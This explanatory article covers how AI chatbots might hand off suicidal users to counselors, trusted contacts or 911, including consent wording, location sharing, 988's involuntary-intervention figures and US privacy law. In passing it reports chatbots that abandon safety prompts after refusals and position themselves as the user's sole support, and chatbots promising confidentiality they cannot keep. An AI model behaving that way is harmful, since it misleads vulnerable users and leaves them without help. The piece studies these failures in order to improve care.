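The new message comes first because it determines how fast the dispatcher sends help. The town, phone number and name help crews find her. Her drinking and her brother affect what crews may encounter at the door. The handoff also says that there is no information about weapons, because the dispatcher might otherwise assume there are none. Her wish to avoid police can no longer decide whether they are sent, but it may affect how officers approach her, or whether the dispatcher sends a mental health team with them.

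The dispatcher does not need her earlier statements about suicide and a plan, since her latest message has superseded them. Her promise not to do anything tonight is now dangerous to include because it could slow the response. The job, the painful event and the AI's guess would not help crews reach her and would put private matters into an emergency record. The 988 number is no longer relevant. The line about Dana's review must be cut because she never saw this version.

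For the trusted contact, go back to midnight and suppose instead that Dana never sends the 12:04 message, but no counselor has joined by 12:15. Months ago she named her friend Sam as her contact. The company could send Sam this message:

> Dana chose you as her trusted contact. Shortly before midnight, she told an AI chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide. No counselor has reached her yet. Please call her now instead of waiting until morning, and ask her directly whether she is safe. If you think she is in immediate danger, or you cannot reach her, call 911. You can also call 988 for advice.

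Sam needs Dana's name, the reason for the message, and the time. Unlike OpenAI's sample alert, this message makes clear that the call should not wait until morning. It also tells Sam that, as far as the company knows, nobody else is with Dana yet, which makes it harder to assume that a professional is already helping her.

The message to Sam leaves out Dana's own words. A counselor is trained in what "I have thought about how" may mean, but Sam could panic at it, and Dana may have to face Sam for years afterwards. Her statement that she won't do anything tonight could reassure Sam enough to go back to sleep. Mentioning the wine would add little, since Sam is going to call either way. Dana should decide whether to tell Sam about the job loss and the painful event. The message also reduces the list of unknowns to one question Sam can ask, and omits the AI's guess because a friend is likely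 to have a better one.

The message doesn't tell Sam that Dana does not want police, though this was harder to decide. Knowing it might help Sam respect her wishes, for example by driving over first, but it might also make Sam hesitate to call 911 when Dana is in immediate danger.

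## How should an AI ask for consent to a handoff?

A person who agrees to chat with a counselor has not necessarily agreed to let the counselor read their whole conversation, find out where they live or call them the next day. An AI system should ask about each of these separately and say plainly what the responder will see and do, including whether they can send police. Where possible, it should also ask before there is a crisis. Asking this way is difficult because a person who gets a real choice may refuse.

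### What people want a chatbot to do

About half of the 202 chatbot users in the November 2026 survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Although 62.4% turned to AI partly to avoid burdening or worrying someone, only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. Many participants therefore had someone they trusted but didn't want to burden or worry them. Among the 21.3% who feared what would happen if they told a professional, one had nobody to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's, if a hospital admitted them.

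The researchers also asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. Participants ranked six possible responses from most to least appropriate. On average, they preferred that the chatbot acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. They were split on immediately connecting the person to a human: 21.8% ranked this first and 24.8% ranked it last. If participants had ranked the responses at random, each figure would have been about 17%.

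Preference for resources or a handoff fell as risk rose. The researchers compared three responses that offered resources or a handoff with three that kept the conversation going, for example by asking what kind of help the person wanted. Scores could range from −3 to +3, with positive scores favoring resources or a handoff. The average was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The last group had almost no preference either way. Because the score combines hotline numbers with live connections, we can't tell from it which of the two appealed less to people at risk.

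These findings all concern a hypothetical disclosure by somebody else, and Varadarajan and colleagues warn that they do not predict what would be safe or effective in a real crisis. The wording may also have affected the answers. The option described a chatbot that would connect the person "immediately", with no suggestion that it would ask first. Some participants who ranked this option last may have objected to the lack of choice rather than to involving a human.

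### Refusing may mean "not yet"

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani et al.) describes AI as a bridge to other people. The researchers collected written accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 experts, including clinicians and advocates. After the conversation they described, 60% of the users took what the researchers considered a positive step: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to someone such as a friend or relative. One user became calm enough to wait until morning and call their regular therapist. Another got frustrated when the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep.

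The study can't show that the chatbots caused these steps, because it had no comparison group. The researchers also recruited through a mental health charity, and most of the users were satisfied with the AI. Only four described turning to it while actively suicidal.

One clinician in the study pointed out that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that someone who confides in a chatbot already wants some kind of help but may not be ready to contact a person. If so, a user who refuses a handoff may mean "not yet", and the chatbot can help them get ready.

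A person who refuses a handoff can also be refusing only the responder offered. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Perhaps chatbots mostly suggested friends to people who had mentioned having some, but the findings are still a reason to offer more than one kind of responder.

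### Five questions instead of one

People often want to tell one person something and keep it from another. In *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness*, a study of people who had talked to a family doctor about suicide, one participant worried about being unable to "decide who gets to know". *Characterizing Silence* describes adolescents who tell one confidant about suicidal thoughts but not another. In *I just held it to myself*, which is about suicidal thoughts around pregnancy, a patient told her therapist about the thoughts but not how far she intended to act on them. If an AI only asks "Can I get you some help?", a yes doesn't establish who the person is willing to tell or how much they want to share.

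No published study appears to have tested consent wording for an AI handoff. The wording below assumes that a company can bring a 988 counselor into its chat, which none of the large companies describes doing yet.

> I can ask a crisis counselor to join this chat. They are a trained person at a 988 center, not an AI. They will see only the first name you gave me unless you decide to send more. They will try to make a plan with you. If they think your life is in immediate danger and you can't agree on a plan, they can ask 911 to send help, even if you don't want it. That could include police, but it is uncommon. If you say no, you can keep talking to me. Would you like me to ask them?

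The message uses "uncommon" instead of a number because the known figure, under 2% of 988 calls, covers all callers, and the chance is presumably higher for someone who has a plan. The sentence about saying no must also be complete, so a company that might alert a trusted contact or call 911 after a refusal has to disclose that here.

The other four questions can be shorter.

| What the user agrees to | Sample wording | What happens after a no |
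|---|---|---|
| Sharing a summary | "This note would save you from starting over. You can change it, send it, or tell the counselor yourself." | The counselor joins without a note |
| Sharing the transcript | "The counselor would like to see the messages around your answer about a plan. Can I show them those?" | The counselor asks the user directly |
| Sharing a location | "Would you tell the counselor where you are, in case you need help in person? They will delete it after this chat." | The conversation continues, and the counselor can ask again |
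| A later call | "Can someone from the center call you tomorrow? Which number is private, and can they leave a message?" | Nobody calls, but the chatbot can ask how things went next time |

Five questions at once would be too many for someone in distress. The system can ask the first one, show the note while the user waits, and leave each of the others until a responder needs the answer. Saying no to one question should not cancel the rest, because a person who wants to keep their transcript private may still badly want to talk to someone.

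The location wording is based on *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025). The research team phoned people who had reported suicidal thoughts, asked where they were in case of an emergency, and told them it would delete the answer after the call. A chatbot should make this promise only if the responder's center will keep it. Whether to act on someone's location against their wishes and whether their consent gives the company a legal basis for sharing the information are separate questions.

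A chatbot can also undermine these questions if it promised confidentiality earlier. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 47.5% of participants said a chatbot had promised them confidentiality, and 69.9% of those participants thought it should. A company can't honestly let its chatbot make that promise if staff may read a conversation or alert someone about it.

### What to do after a refusal

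Current chatbots handle refusals poorly. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but they varied widely in how long they continued. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals.

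Neither giving up quickly nor repeating the same advice is good. The chatbots that stopped urging the user to get help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. But Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated itself, and after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help after a refusal asked what was stopping them. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner.

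The simulated user never explained a refusal, as a real person might. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and banners that companies add to their apps, and they tested referrals instead of handoffs because these chatbots had no handoff to offer. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

If someone declines a handoff, a sensible approach is to ask once about the obstacle and then change the offer, since repeating the same offer ten times is closer to pressure than to consent. The chatbot could say, "That's okay. Is it talking to a stranger, what they might do, or something else?" Someone who fears the police may accept a friend. Someone who can't talk aloud at home may accept a text chat, and the participant caring for a husband with Alzheimer's might accept help working out who could stay with him. If the answer is still no, the chatbot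 should keep asking about safety and return to the offer if the danger grows.

### Asking before a crisis

Users can also decide in advance, while they are thinking clearly, as they can with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. They may even want that decision to hold if they object later. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) examined a form of advance consent in which people instruct clinicians to treat them even if they refuse during a severe episode. Of 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views, 82% endorsed the idea, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Among the 65 who rejected it, 40% said their thinking was still valid at those times.

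The survey's response rate was under 6%, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Bipolar disorder also has distinct episodes, which makes it easier to say which self should decide. But someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go within an evening may be thinking clearly for most of that time.

Psychiatric advance directives are a broader version of the same idea. In these documents, people state how they want to be treated if a future crisis impairs their ability to decide. A directive need not allow anyone to override a refusal. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, tested directives in a randomized trial in France. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been hospitalized involuntarily within the past year. Peer workers,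 who have personal experience of mental illness and whose job is to support others, offered one group help writing a directive. The control group received information about directives and were free to write one.

Over the next year, 27.0% of the peer worker group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. The groups differed less in the share of people admitted to a hospital for any reason (35.7% and 39.9%), and that difference was not statistically significant. So the change may mainly have been that more people went in voluntarily.

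The directive itself probably explains only part of the benefit. Planning with someone who understood may have helped even when nobody read the plan. Of the 107 people in the peer worker group who completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and care followed it in 22 cases. The difference between the groups in the number of people with a compulsory admission was larger, at 26.

Other results are mixed. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which similar documents reduced detentions by up to 25%. *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* (Nomura and Kanou, 2026) notes that joint crisis plans did not reduce compulsory treatment in a large British trial. It also cites a study in which staff looked at directives in only about 20% of crises, though care matched the instructions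 67% of the time when they did. Nomura and Kanou argue that such trials have not tested the plans fairly, because nobody made sure that staff could find and follow them.

A chatbot could solve part of this problem because the user's preferences would be in the same account as the conversation. The system could check them instantly and copy the relevant ones into the handoff note. Getting people to record any preferences would be harder. In the French trial, 54.6% of people who were offered a peer worker's help completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of the control group. A page in a chatbot's settings is more like what the control group got. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, but very few people have completed one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

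Advance consent works best as a starting point for asking again in the moment. If Dana had named Sam and allowed the company to tell Sam about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could say, "You chose Sam for a night like this. Shall I message Sam now?" This is easier to answer than a question about an unknown counselor. An earlier refusal should not be final either, since a person who ruled out counselors in March may want one in November.

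The hardest case is a user who agreed to a handoff in advance but refuses it now. Self-binding directives depend on establishing that the person can no longer make the decision, and Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main concern about such directives, even when clinicians are involved. A chatbot should not make that judgment alone. The rules Nomura and Kanou propose for overriding a patient's plan would also suit a company. They specify who may override the plan and under what conditions, and require that person to record the reason and promptly explain it to the patient.

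### Does asking put people at risk?

The main objection to asking is that a person close to suicide can refuse, and the crisis may be distorting their judgment. Some evidence supports this objection. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, and the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests the same.

In Knorr and Ammerman's study, adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts could decline check-ins with the research team. They answered short surveys on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone reported moderate or strong thoughts of killing themselves, the team tried to reach them within 12 hours. Of the 54 people the team tried to reach, 33 completed at least one check-in. Of the other 21, 15 replied but did not go ahead, and six never responded. The team took no further action, because the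 surveys alone did not show that anyone was at imminent risk.

The reply to the objection is that secret escalation teaches people to stop disclosing, which eventually leaves the system with nothing to act on. The same study gives this some support. Among 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 59% had hidden or understated them at least once. Among those who considered doing so, the most common reason was to avoid being contacted. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, although none of the study's 78 check-ins led to a police visit or a hospital admission.

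The team had explained the escalation rules to everyone beforehand, including that survey answers alone would not bring emergency services. The study therefore suggests that people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid unwanted contact even when they know what will happen. It can't show how many would have hidden them anyway, because every participant was subject to check-ins. When Knorr and Ammerman asked what would make people comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts, 23 of the 43 who gave a usable answer wanted the study to drop or not require certain safety procedures, such as check-ins. Only six asked for detailed information about the rules. Being honest with users about police involvement will therefore lead some to say less.

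Other research suggests that secrecy makes things worse. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* looked at adolescents whose health care providers had told their parents. Those whose provider had not involved them thought they were less likely to disclose again. This is only a correlation, but it is the closest evidence on whether it matters to involve someone when telling their family. Uncertainty can also keep people quiet. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student held back from a new counselor because they did not know what the counselor would do or what the reporting laws were. Clear rules might have helped that student.

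No study has randomly assigned chatbot users to either a system that asks for consent or one that escalates without asking, so the size of either effect is unknown. The case for asking is still stronger in most conversations. The benefit of overriding someone depends on how much the responder can help. When a person's suicidal thoughts were worse than usual in Knorr and Ammerman's study, a check-in lowered their next score by only 0.27 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Check-ins may do more for people in greater danger. But most users who mention suicide are not about to act, so the system has time to ask them again if they refuse.

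The user also finds out about a secret handoff when someone calls or knocks, and may then tell others. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analyzed TikTok posts in which people described, often with regret, being hospitalized after answering honestly. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could discourage far more people from speaking openly than it hands off to responders.

When someone is about to act, the company may have to call 911 despite a refusal. The chatbot should normally still tell the user about the call and the reason for it, as Dana's did at 12:05. The user can then unlock the door, ask for an ambulance instead of police, or say that they have changed their mind.

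## When should a person's location be passed on?

An approximate location, such as a town, lets a service choose a counselor who knows the area, while a precise one lets somebody come to the user's door. An AI system can use an approximate location whenever a user needs local help. A company should give out a precise location without the user's agreement only when a trained person has judged that the user is dying or about to attempt suicide, and that nothing less drastic will keep them safe. The 988 Lifeline already follows roughly this rule, and people disagree sharply about whether it prevents more deaths than it causes.

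### What each service can know

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US phone companies. The FCC's *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2025) distinguishes georouting from geolocation. Georouting directs a call or text to a nearby center without revealing exactly where the phone is, while geolocation finds a precise position such as a street address. Under the definition in the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025), georouting data must be too coarse to identify even the cell tower that received the message. Hepburn's *911–988 Interoperability Requires Improved Tracking and Federal Framework* quotes Tia Dole, who leads the 988 Lifeline at Vibrant: "We won't be able to track people like 911 does."

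The 988 Lifeline does not yet have georouting for every kind of contact. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how routing worked in March 2026 and which deadlines remain:

- Calls go to a center near the caller's approximate location. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon already send this information, and smaller carriers must do so by December 14, 2026.
- Texts still follow the area code of the phone number. The three largest carriers must start sending approximate locations by April 16, 2027, and smaller carriers by October 16, 2028.
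- Chats follow a zip code that the person types before the chat begins.

An area code can be years out of date. The FCC cites a 2016 estimate that about 10% of US adults had a cell phone number from a state they did not live in. Someone who moved from Texas to Virginia and kept their number could text 988 today and reach a counselor who knows the clinics in Texas rather than Virginia. The new rules cover only calls and texts to 988, so they don't help someone typing to a chatbot.

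A 911 center can find a phone much more precisely. In an emergency, the phone company can switch on a phone's GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and it must report the position to within 50 meters, according to *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024). Trans Lifeline, which runs a peer support line for trans people, helped fund that report, which is highly critical of 988.

Locating a person takes longer if they contacted 988 instead of 911. The 911 center then has to ask the phone company to locate the phone, and in most states the police must approve the request first. If the phone is in another center's area, the first center has to find the right one and pass the case on. According to Leigh and colleagues, this takes at least 15 to 20 minutes and sometimes several hours, partly because some carriers still want the request by fax. If the person can still type or talk, asking for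 their address is much faster.

| Who has it | What they may know | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 911 center | The position of a phone | The phone may not be with the person, and 50 meters can cover several buildings |
| 988 center, by call | The caller's general area | It doesn't show a street or an address |
| 988 center, by text | The area code | The person may have moved and kept the number |
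| 988 center, by chat | A typed zip code and an IP address | The person can type any zip code |
| AI service | The IP address of the user's connection | A VPN, which relays traffic through another computer, can make the user appear to be in another city or country |
| AI service | A billing address | It may be a parent's home, an office, or an apartment the user has left |
| AI service | The device's location, if the user has allowed it | The last reading may be hours old |

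### The 988 Lifeline's threshold

Under the 988 Lifeline's safety policy, a counselor must ask every person whether they have had recent suicidal thoughts or done anything that day to harm themselves. According to the guide to the policy, risk may be imminent if someone wants to die, intends to, and is capable of acting on that intent, and if the harm is likely "in the very near future". An attempt in progress is a separate category, for people who have already done something that was meant to kill them or could kill them.

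Involuntary emergency intervention is a last resort, so imminent risk alone does not justify calling 911. The counselor must first try less invasive options, such as a safety plan, a visit from a relative, or a mobile crisis team. If those fail, or an attempt is already in progress, the policy requires the center to request help with or without the person's consent.

The supervisor who reviews the case afterward also checks whether the counselor asked about a psychiatric advance directive. The 988 Lifeline says a formal review provides accountability "when an individual's right to choose is taken away".

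The policy was due for review by May 27, 2026. As of early December, no revised version appears to be public, so the 2024 rules are probably still in force. A delay would not be unusual, since the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) was due for review in December 2023 and was revised six months late.

The policy does not say how many minutes or hours "the very near future" covers, so the threshold is less exact than it sounds. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, an analysis published by Vibrant, Drapeau (2024) accepts that two counselors may judge the same situation differently. He cites figures from four centers in 2007, before the current policy, when one center sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%.

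### How often help comes without consent

Drapeau analyzed reports from two groups of centers for periods that began in 2019 and ended in September 2023. The first group were centers that Vibrant initially paid extra to report on imminent risk. The second were the national backup centers, which take calls that local centers do not answer in time.

| | Reporting centers | National backup centers |
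|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Calls on which emergency services were sent | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Calls at imminent risk | 66,209 | 37,924 |
| Help sent with consent, as a share of imminent-risk calls | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Help sent without consent | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| Help sent, but nobody could find the person | 8.4% | 5.4% |

These figures mean that about 0.8% of all callers, and between a fifth and a quarter of callers at imminent risk, had help sent without their consent. In about 13% of the cases in which a center sent help, responders could not find the person (last row), which matters for anyone designing a location system.

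The percentages are less certain than they look because centers counted imminent-risk calls and emergency responses separately. Some of the responses may have followed calls that centers hadn't recorded as imminent risk. Reporting was also voluntary, and the first group shrank from 92 centers to 20.

A smaller study that Drapeau describes, Gould and colleagues (2016), avoids the first problem because counselors filled in a form for each imminent-risk call. It covers 491 forms from eight centers. Counselors sent help without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of cases and with it in 19.1%. When an attempt was in progress, they sent help without cooperation in 47.5% of cases.

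Involuntary help is also more common when someone other than the person at risk calls. In 2021, centers sent help without the person's consent in 28.3% of imminent-risk calls from third parties, and with consent in 16%. An AI company that calls 988 about a user would also be a third party, so the center may well send help without the user's consent.

Critics think the usual figure of under 2% is misleading. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, puts the figure at 7.8% by adding three averages from a 2022 survey of states: police sent on 3.6% of calls, ambulances on 1.9%, and transfers to 911 on 2.3%. This total is probably too high because the averages come from different sets of states, one call can lead to both police and an ambulance, and about half of the contacts went to centers outside 988. A few states also pull the averages up. In the median state, centers sent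 police on 2.0% of calls.

Mad in America's figures from New Mexico are more useful. Of the calls to the state's crisis line that were mainly about suicidal feelings, 15.1% led to what the website classes as a coercive intervention, in which staff contacted 911 or the police. The rate for all callers is low partly because many of them are not suicidal, so a chatbot that tells a suicidal user "less than 2%" would be giving them the wrong figure.

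### The case for sending help anyway

A person who has lost consciousness cannot accept or refuse an ambulance, and help will not reach them unless someone passes on their location.

The 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) gives three reasons to act when someone is able to respond but refuses help. People who contact a suicide prevention service are usually ambivalent about dying. Severe distress can prevent them from thinking of other ways to reduce their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may also impair their judgment. On this view, the refusal may come from a temporary state, and the person could not reconsider it if they died.

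The rule also exists because crisis lines once did too little. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to crisis centers in an earlier network. They heard 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in six of them and made no attempt at a rescue in ten others. According to Drapeau, these findings led the Lifeline to write its guidelines on imminent risk.

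No study appears to have measured how many people survive because a crisis line sent help against their wishes. Mad in America reports that SAMHSA told Congress in 2024 that "no research" validates the policy. A controlled trial would be very hard to justify because it would leave some people without help during a suicide attempt.

The evidence for 988 as a whole is better. Shastri (2026), in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years*, reports on a JAMA study that found nearly 4,400 fewer suicides than researchers had expected among people aged 15 to 23 between July 2022 and December 2024. If 988 caused the drop, it did so with involuntary intervention in place, so the policy has not stopped the service from preventing suicides. But anything that keeps people from calling could then lead to more deaths.

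### The case against it

Trans Lifeline and other critics want crisis lines to send help only with consent. Leigh and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had lived through a mental health crisis and interviewed 26. Participants who had emergency responders sent to them after contacting a hotline described police violence, forced hospitalization and medication, and sexual assault. Some said their suicidal thoughts had worsened or they had lost their jobs. Even participants who had no bad experience with the police said they would rather the police had not come, according to the public broadcaster WFYI (2024).

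Emily Wu Truong, one of the callers Mad in America interviewed, phoned 988 near the anniversary of her father's death. She says she was not actively suicidal. Paramedics took her to an emergency room. A psychiatric hospital then held her for two days and offered her drugs but no therapy, and the bill was $4,500.

Another caller, a law student, says the counselor threatened to send the police unless she went to a psychiatric facility, so she drove there herself. The 988 Lifeline counts an emergency response as voluntary only if the person agreed without coercion. But nobody sent a response in her case, so it would probably not appear in the statistics.

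The 988 Lifeline concedes much of this and requires centers to teach counselors that police encounters can end in injury or death, that Black and Indigenous people, other people of color, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people face particular dangers, and that the experience can deter someone from seeking help again. The disagreement is about whether these harms mean force should be used rarely or never.

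Critics also doubt that counselors can tell who is about to die. Leigh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 50 years of research in which predictions of suicide were hardly better than chance. This is a strong argument against sending police because of a prediction, but it is much weaker when a person says they have already acted, because the counselor then has little to predict.

Far more people fear a police visit than receive one. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% were concerned that 988 would send law enforcement and 40% that they might be forced to go to a hospital. Of the 75 people in Leigh and colleagues' survey who were unlikely to contact a hotline again, 88% did not want to deal with emergency responders, and 61% did not want anyone to find their location without permission. Half of that survey's respondents were trans, so these percentages do not describe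 callers in general, but they suggest that the policy deters some of the people with most reason to fear the police.

Emily Krebs, who studies suicide at Fordham University, told Mad in America that a consent-only policy "may indeed result in some callers' deaths", but that it would let more people call without fear and save more lives overall. Trans Lifeline, BlackLine and Samaritans NYC already have consent-only policies.

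Krebs could be right, but there is no evidence to check her claim against. About eight of every 1,000 calls in Drapeau's data led to help without consent. Checking the claim would require knowing how many of those eight people would otherwise have died, and how many others died because they were too afraid to call. The polls measure worry, but nobody has counted the people who avoided calling and came to harm.

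The evidence best supports sending an ambulance only when an attempt is in progress and the person cannot or will not get help. The person is then likely to die if responders wait, and the location may be the only thing they lack. The case for sending an ambulance is much weaker when the person is still talking and a counselor only predicts an attempt. Eight of the 33 callers in Mishara and colleagues' study changed their minds during an attempt, so continuing the conversation can work even after an attempt has begun.

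It also matters who responds. The Vera Institute, which works on criminal justice reform, notes that an involuntary response often means police because many places have no civilian team to send. Telling the person that help is coming is another easy improvement. In a 2023 survey by CrisisCrowd, some counselors said they had learned how to tell a caller that help was coming without the caller's consent, while others had been trained never to mention it.

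### Keeping the two uses apart in an AI service

A chatbot rarely needs more than a town or zip code to choose a local service, and it can ask the user for that. If it guesses from the IP address, it should show the guess: "I think you're in Ohio. Is that right?" A wrong guess does little harm, because the user can correct it before contacting anyone.

If an AI service could bring a 988 counselor into its chat, it should send a zip code that the user has confirmed. The FCC cites a 2024 poll in which 52% said they would be more likely to use 988 if it connected them to a center in their area or state. But local centers answered about 39% of 988 chats in September 2025, according to GAO, and counselors at the national centers know less about what is available nearby.

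Sending a responder requires a street address and often an apartment number. A wrong address can bring armed police to a stranger's home while the person in danger waits. The company should therefore store precise locations separately, so the chatbot can see the town but only trained staff handling an emergency can open the coordinates or billing address. Georouting protects callers in a similar way, because 988 never receives their location, so counselors cannot misuse it.

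A barrier between a crisis service and location tracing can disappear later. The federal government turned down Vibrant's requests for direct access to 911's tracing technology, but Mad in America reports that a private company has since connected a 988 center in South Carolina to it. A company that promises users this separation should tell them if it changes.

When staff do pass on a precise location, they should say where it came from, as with any other detail, and how old it is. Suppose the company had more information about Dana when she stopped replying at 12:04. Her phone last reported a street in Dayton at 11:55, her billing address is in Columbus, and her IP address points to Chicago. The staff member should start with the Dayton street, because it is recent and matches the town she typed. The Columbus address is worth giving as a second possibility, labeled as a billing address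 that may be old. The Chicago location probably comes from a VPN, and the dispatcher needs it only if someone plans to trace the connection.

### Should software ever send someone by itself?

The argument for letting software call 911 is that it is faster than a staff review like OpenAI's, which can take up to an hour. Some phones and watches also call emergency services automatically when they detect a serious car crash and the owner does not respond.

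A crash sensor detects something that has already happened, but a chatbot usually has to infer danger from words, which may come from a novel, a song or a friend's message. Software also has no agreed standard to copy, given that one 988 center sent help 17 times as often as another. Automatic calls would be easy to abuse, because anyone who got into another person's account could type a false threat and have police sent to the billing address.

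The 988 Lifeline's rule also requires someone to try the alternatives, consult a supervisor and answer for the decision afterward, which software cannot do alone. An AI system should therefore prepare everything but leave the decision to a person. It can flag the conversation, collect the possible locations, identify the right 911 center and bring in a trained person within a minute or two.

The reviewer must be free to disagree with the software. Mad in America says that Canada's 988 service uses AI to flag people for police or ambulance visits, and warns that such alerts could bias or pressure counselors. A reviewer should read the user's own messages before seeing any risk rating, and should be able to join the chat, because someone who can only approve or reject an alert cannot try anything less invasive.

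The user can also be the one who decides to pass on their location. If a user asks for an ambulance and gives an address, the software should place the call at once, without waiting for a reviewer.

The hardest case is a user who says they have attempted suicide and then stops replying when no staff member is available. An automatic call would probably be better than no call, although no study has tested this. A company could ask users in advance, when they choose a trusted contact, whether they would want such a call, and let them enter the address where they usually are. It should also employ enough staff that automatic calls are almost never needed.

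## What does privacy law allow and require?

In the US, a company can generally pass on whatever a user agrees to share. Without that agreement, federal law lets it tell a 911 center about an emergency, but might not let it tell a friend or a crisis line. The rules depend mostly on who runs the AI, so the law can protect the same statement about suicide strongly in a clinic's app and much less in a general chatbot. A dozen states also have laws on what companion chatbots must do when a user seems suicidal, but none appears to require a live transfer to a person.

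### When HIPAA applies

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on health privacy. It applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and clinicians who exchange information electronically for purposes such as billing insurance. It also applies to their business associates, the contractors who handle patients' information for them.

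A telehealth service that bills insurers electronically is a "covered entity" under HIPAA, so the law protects what patients tell its AI about their symptoms. A technology company that runs the AI for the service is a "business associate" and must sign a contract that limits what it does with patients' answers. Someone who types the same answers into their own ChatGPT account doesn't have this protection, because OpenAI is not acting for their clinic or insurer. A telehealth service that takes only cash may also fall outside HIPAA.

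HIPAA allows a covered service to share a patient's information with another clinician for treatment without the patient's written permission. It usually requires services to share only the minimum necessary, but treatment is an exception, so the AI could lawfully forward a full transcript to the therapist who takes over.

*§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, in the federal government's online regulations (eCFR), contains the most important exception for a crisis. A covered entity can share information without permission if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, which could include a dispatcher, a relative or a friend. The exception permits a warning but does not require one, and the minimum-necessary rule generally applies.

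The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, says in *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* that it would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that a patient poses such a threat. An AI's alert may not get the same deference. HIPAA's regulation presumes good faith when the belief comes from the covered entity's actual knowledge, or from a credible statement by "a person with apparent knowledge or authority". A risk score from software fits neither description well. A clinician who reads the patient's messages before deciding is in a stronger legal position, which is another reason to leave the decision to a person.

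HIPAA also lets a covered service notify a relative, or someone else responsible for the patient's care, of the patient's location and general condition. If the patient is available and able to decide, GPO's *45 CFR § 164.512* (2020) lets the service do this by getting the patient's agreement, giving them a chance to object, or reasonably inferring that they don't object. A telehealth AI can ask the patient whether they agree to the notification.

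Another set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, gives stricter protection to records of treatment for drug or alcohol problems. The rules apply to treatment programs that receive federal assistance, which includes taking part in Medicare. A program normally needs written consent even to share a patient's records with another clinician, although a 2024 revision lets one consent cover all future treatment, payment and health care operations. If the program cannot get consent first in a medical emergency, it can tell medical personnel what they need to know, but it must then document the disclosure.

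Part 2 has no equivalent of HIPAA's exception for warning a friend. An addiction clinic's AI could help staff brief paramedics about an overdose, but the clinic would need the patient's consent to send the same information to the patient's brother. Part 2 does not apply when Dana, the invented user, tells a general chatbot that she has had some wine, because the chatbot isn't part of a treatment program.

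### What a general chatbot company can disclose

For companies not covered by HIPAA, the most relevant federal law is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with services like email in mind. It treats the contents of communications differently from records about a customer, such as a name, billing address or IP address. It also treats government bodies differently from everyone else.

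According to FindLaw's text of the act, a provider can share the contents of communications with anyone if the user consents. It can also share them with a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The emergency exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency, so it does not justify sending months of chat history. The same two exceptions apply to records, but the act also lets a provider give records to anyone outside government without an emergency.

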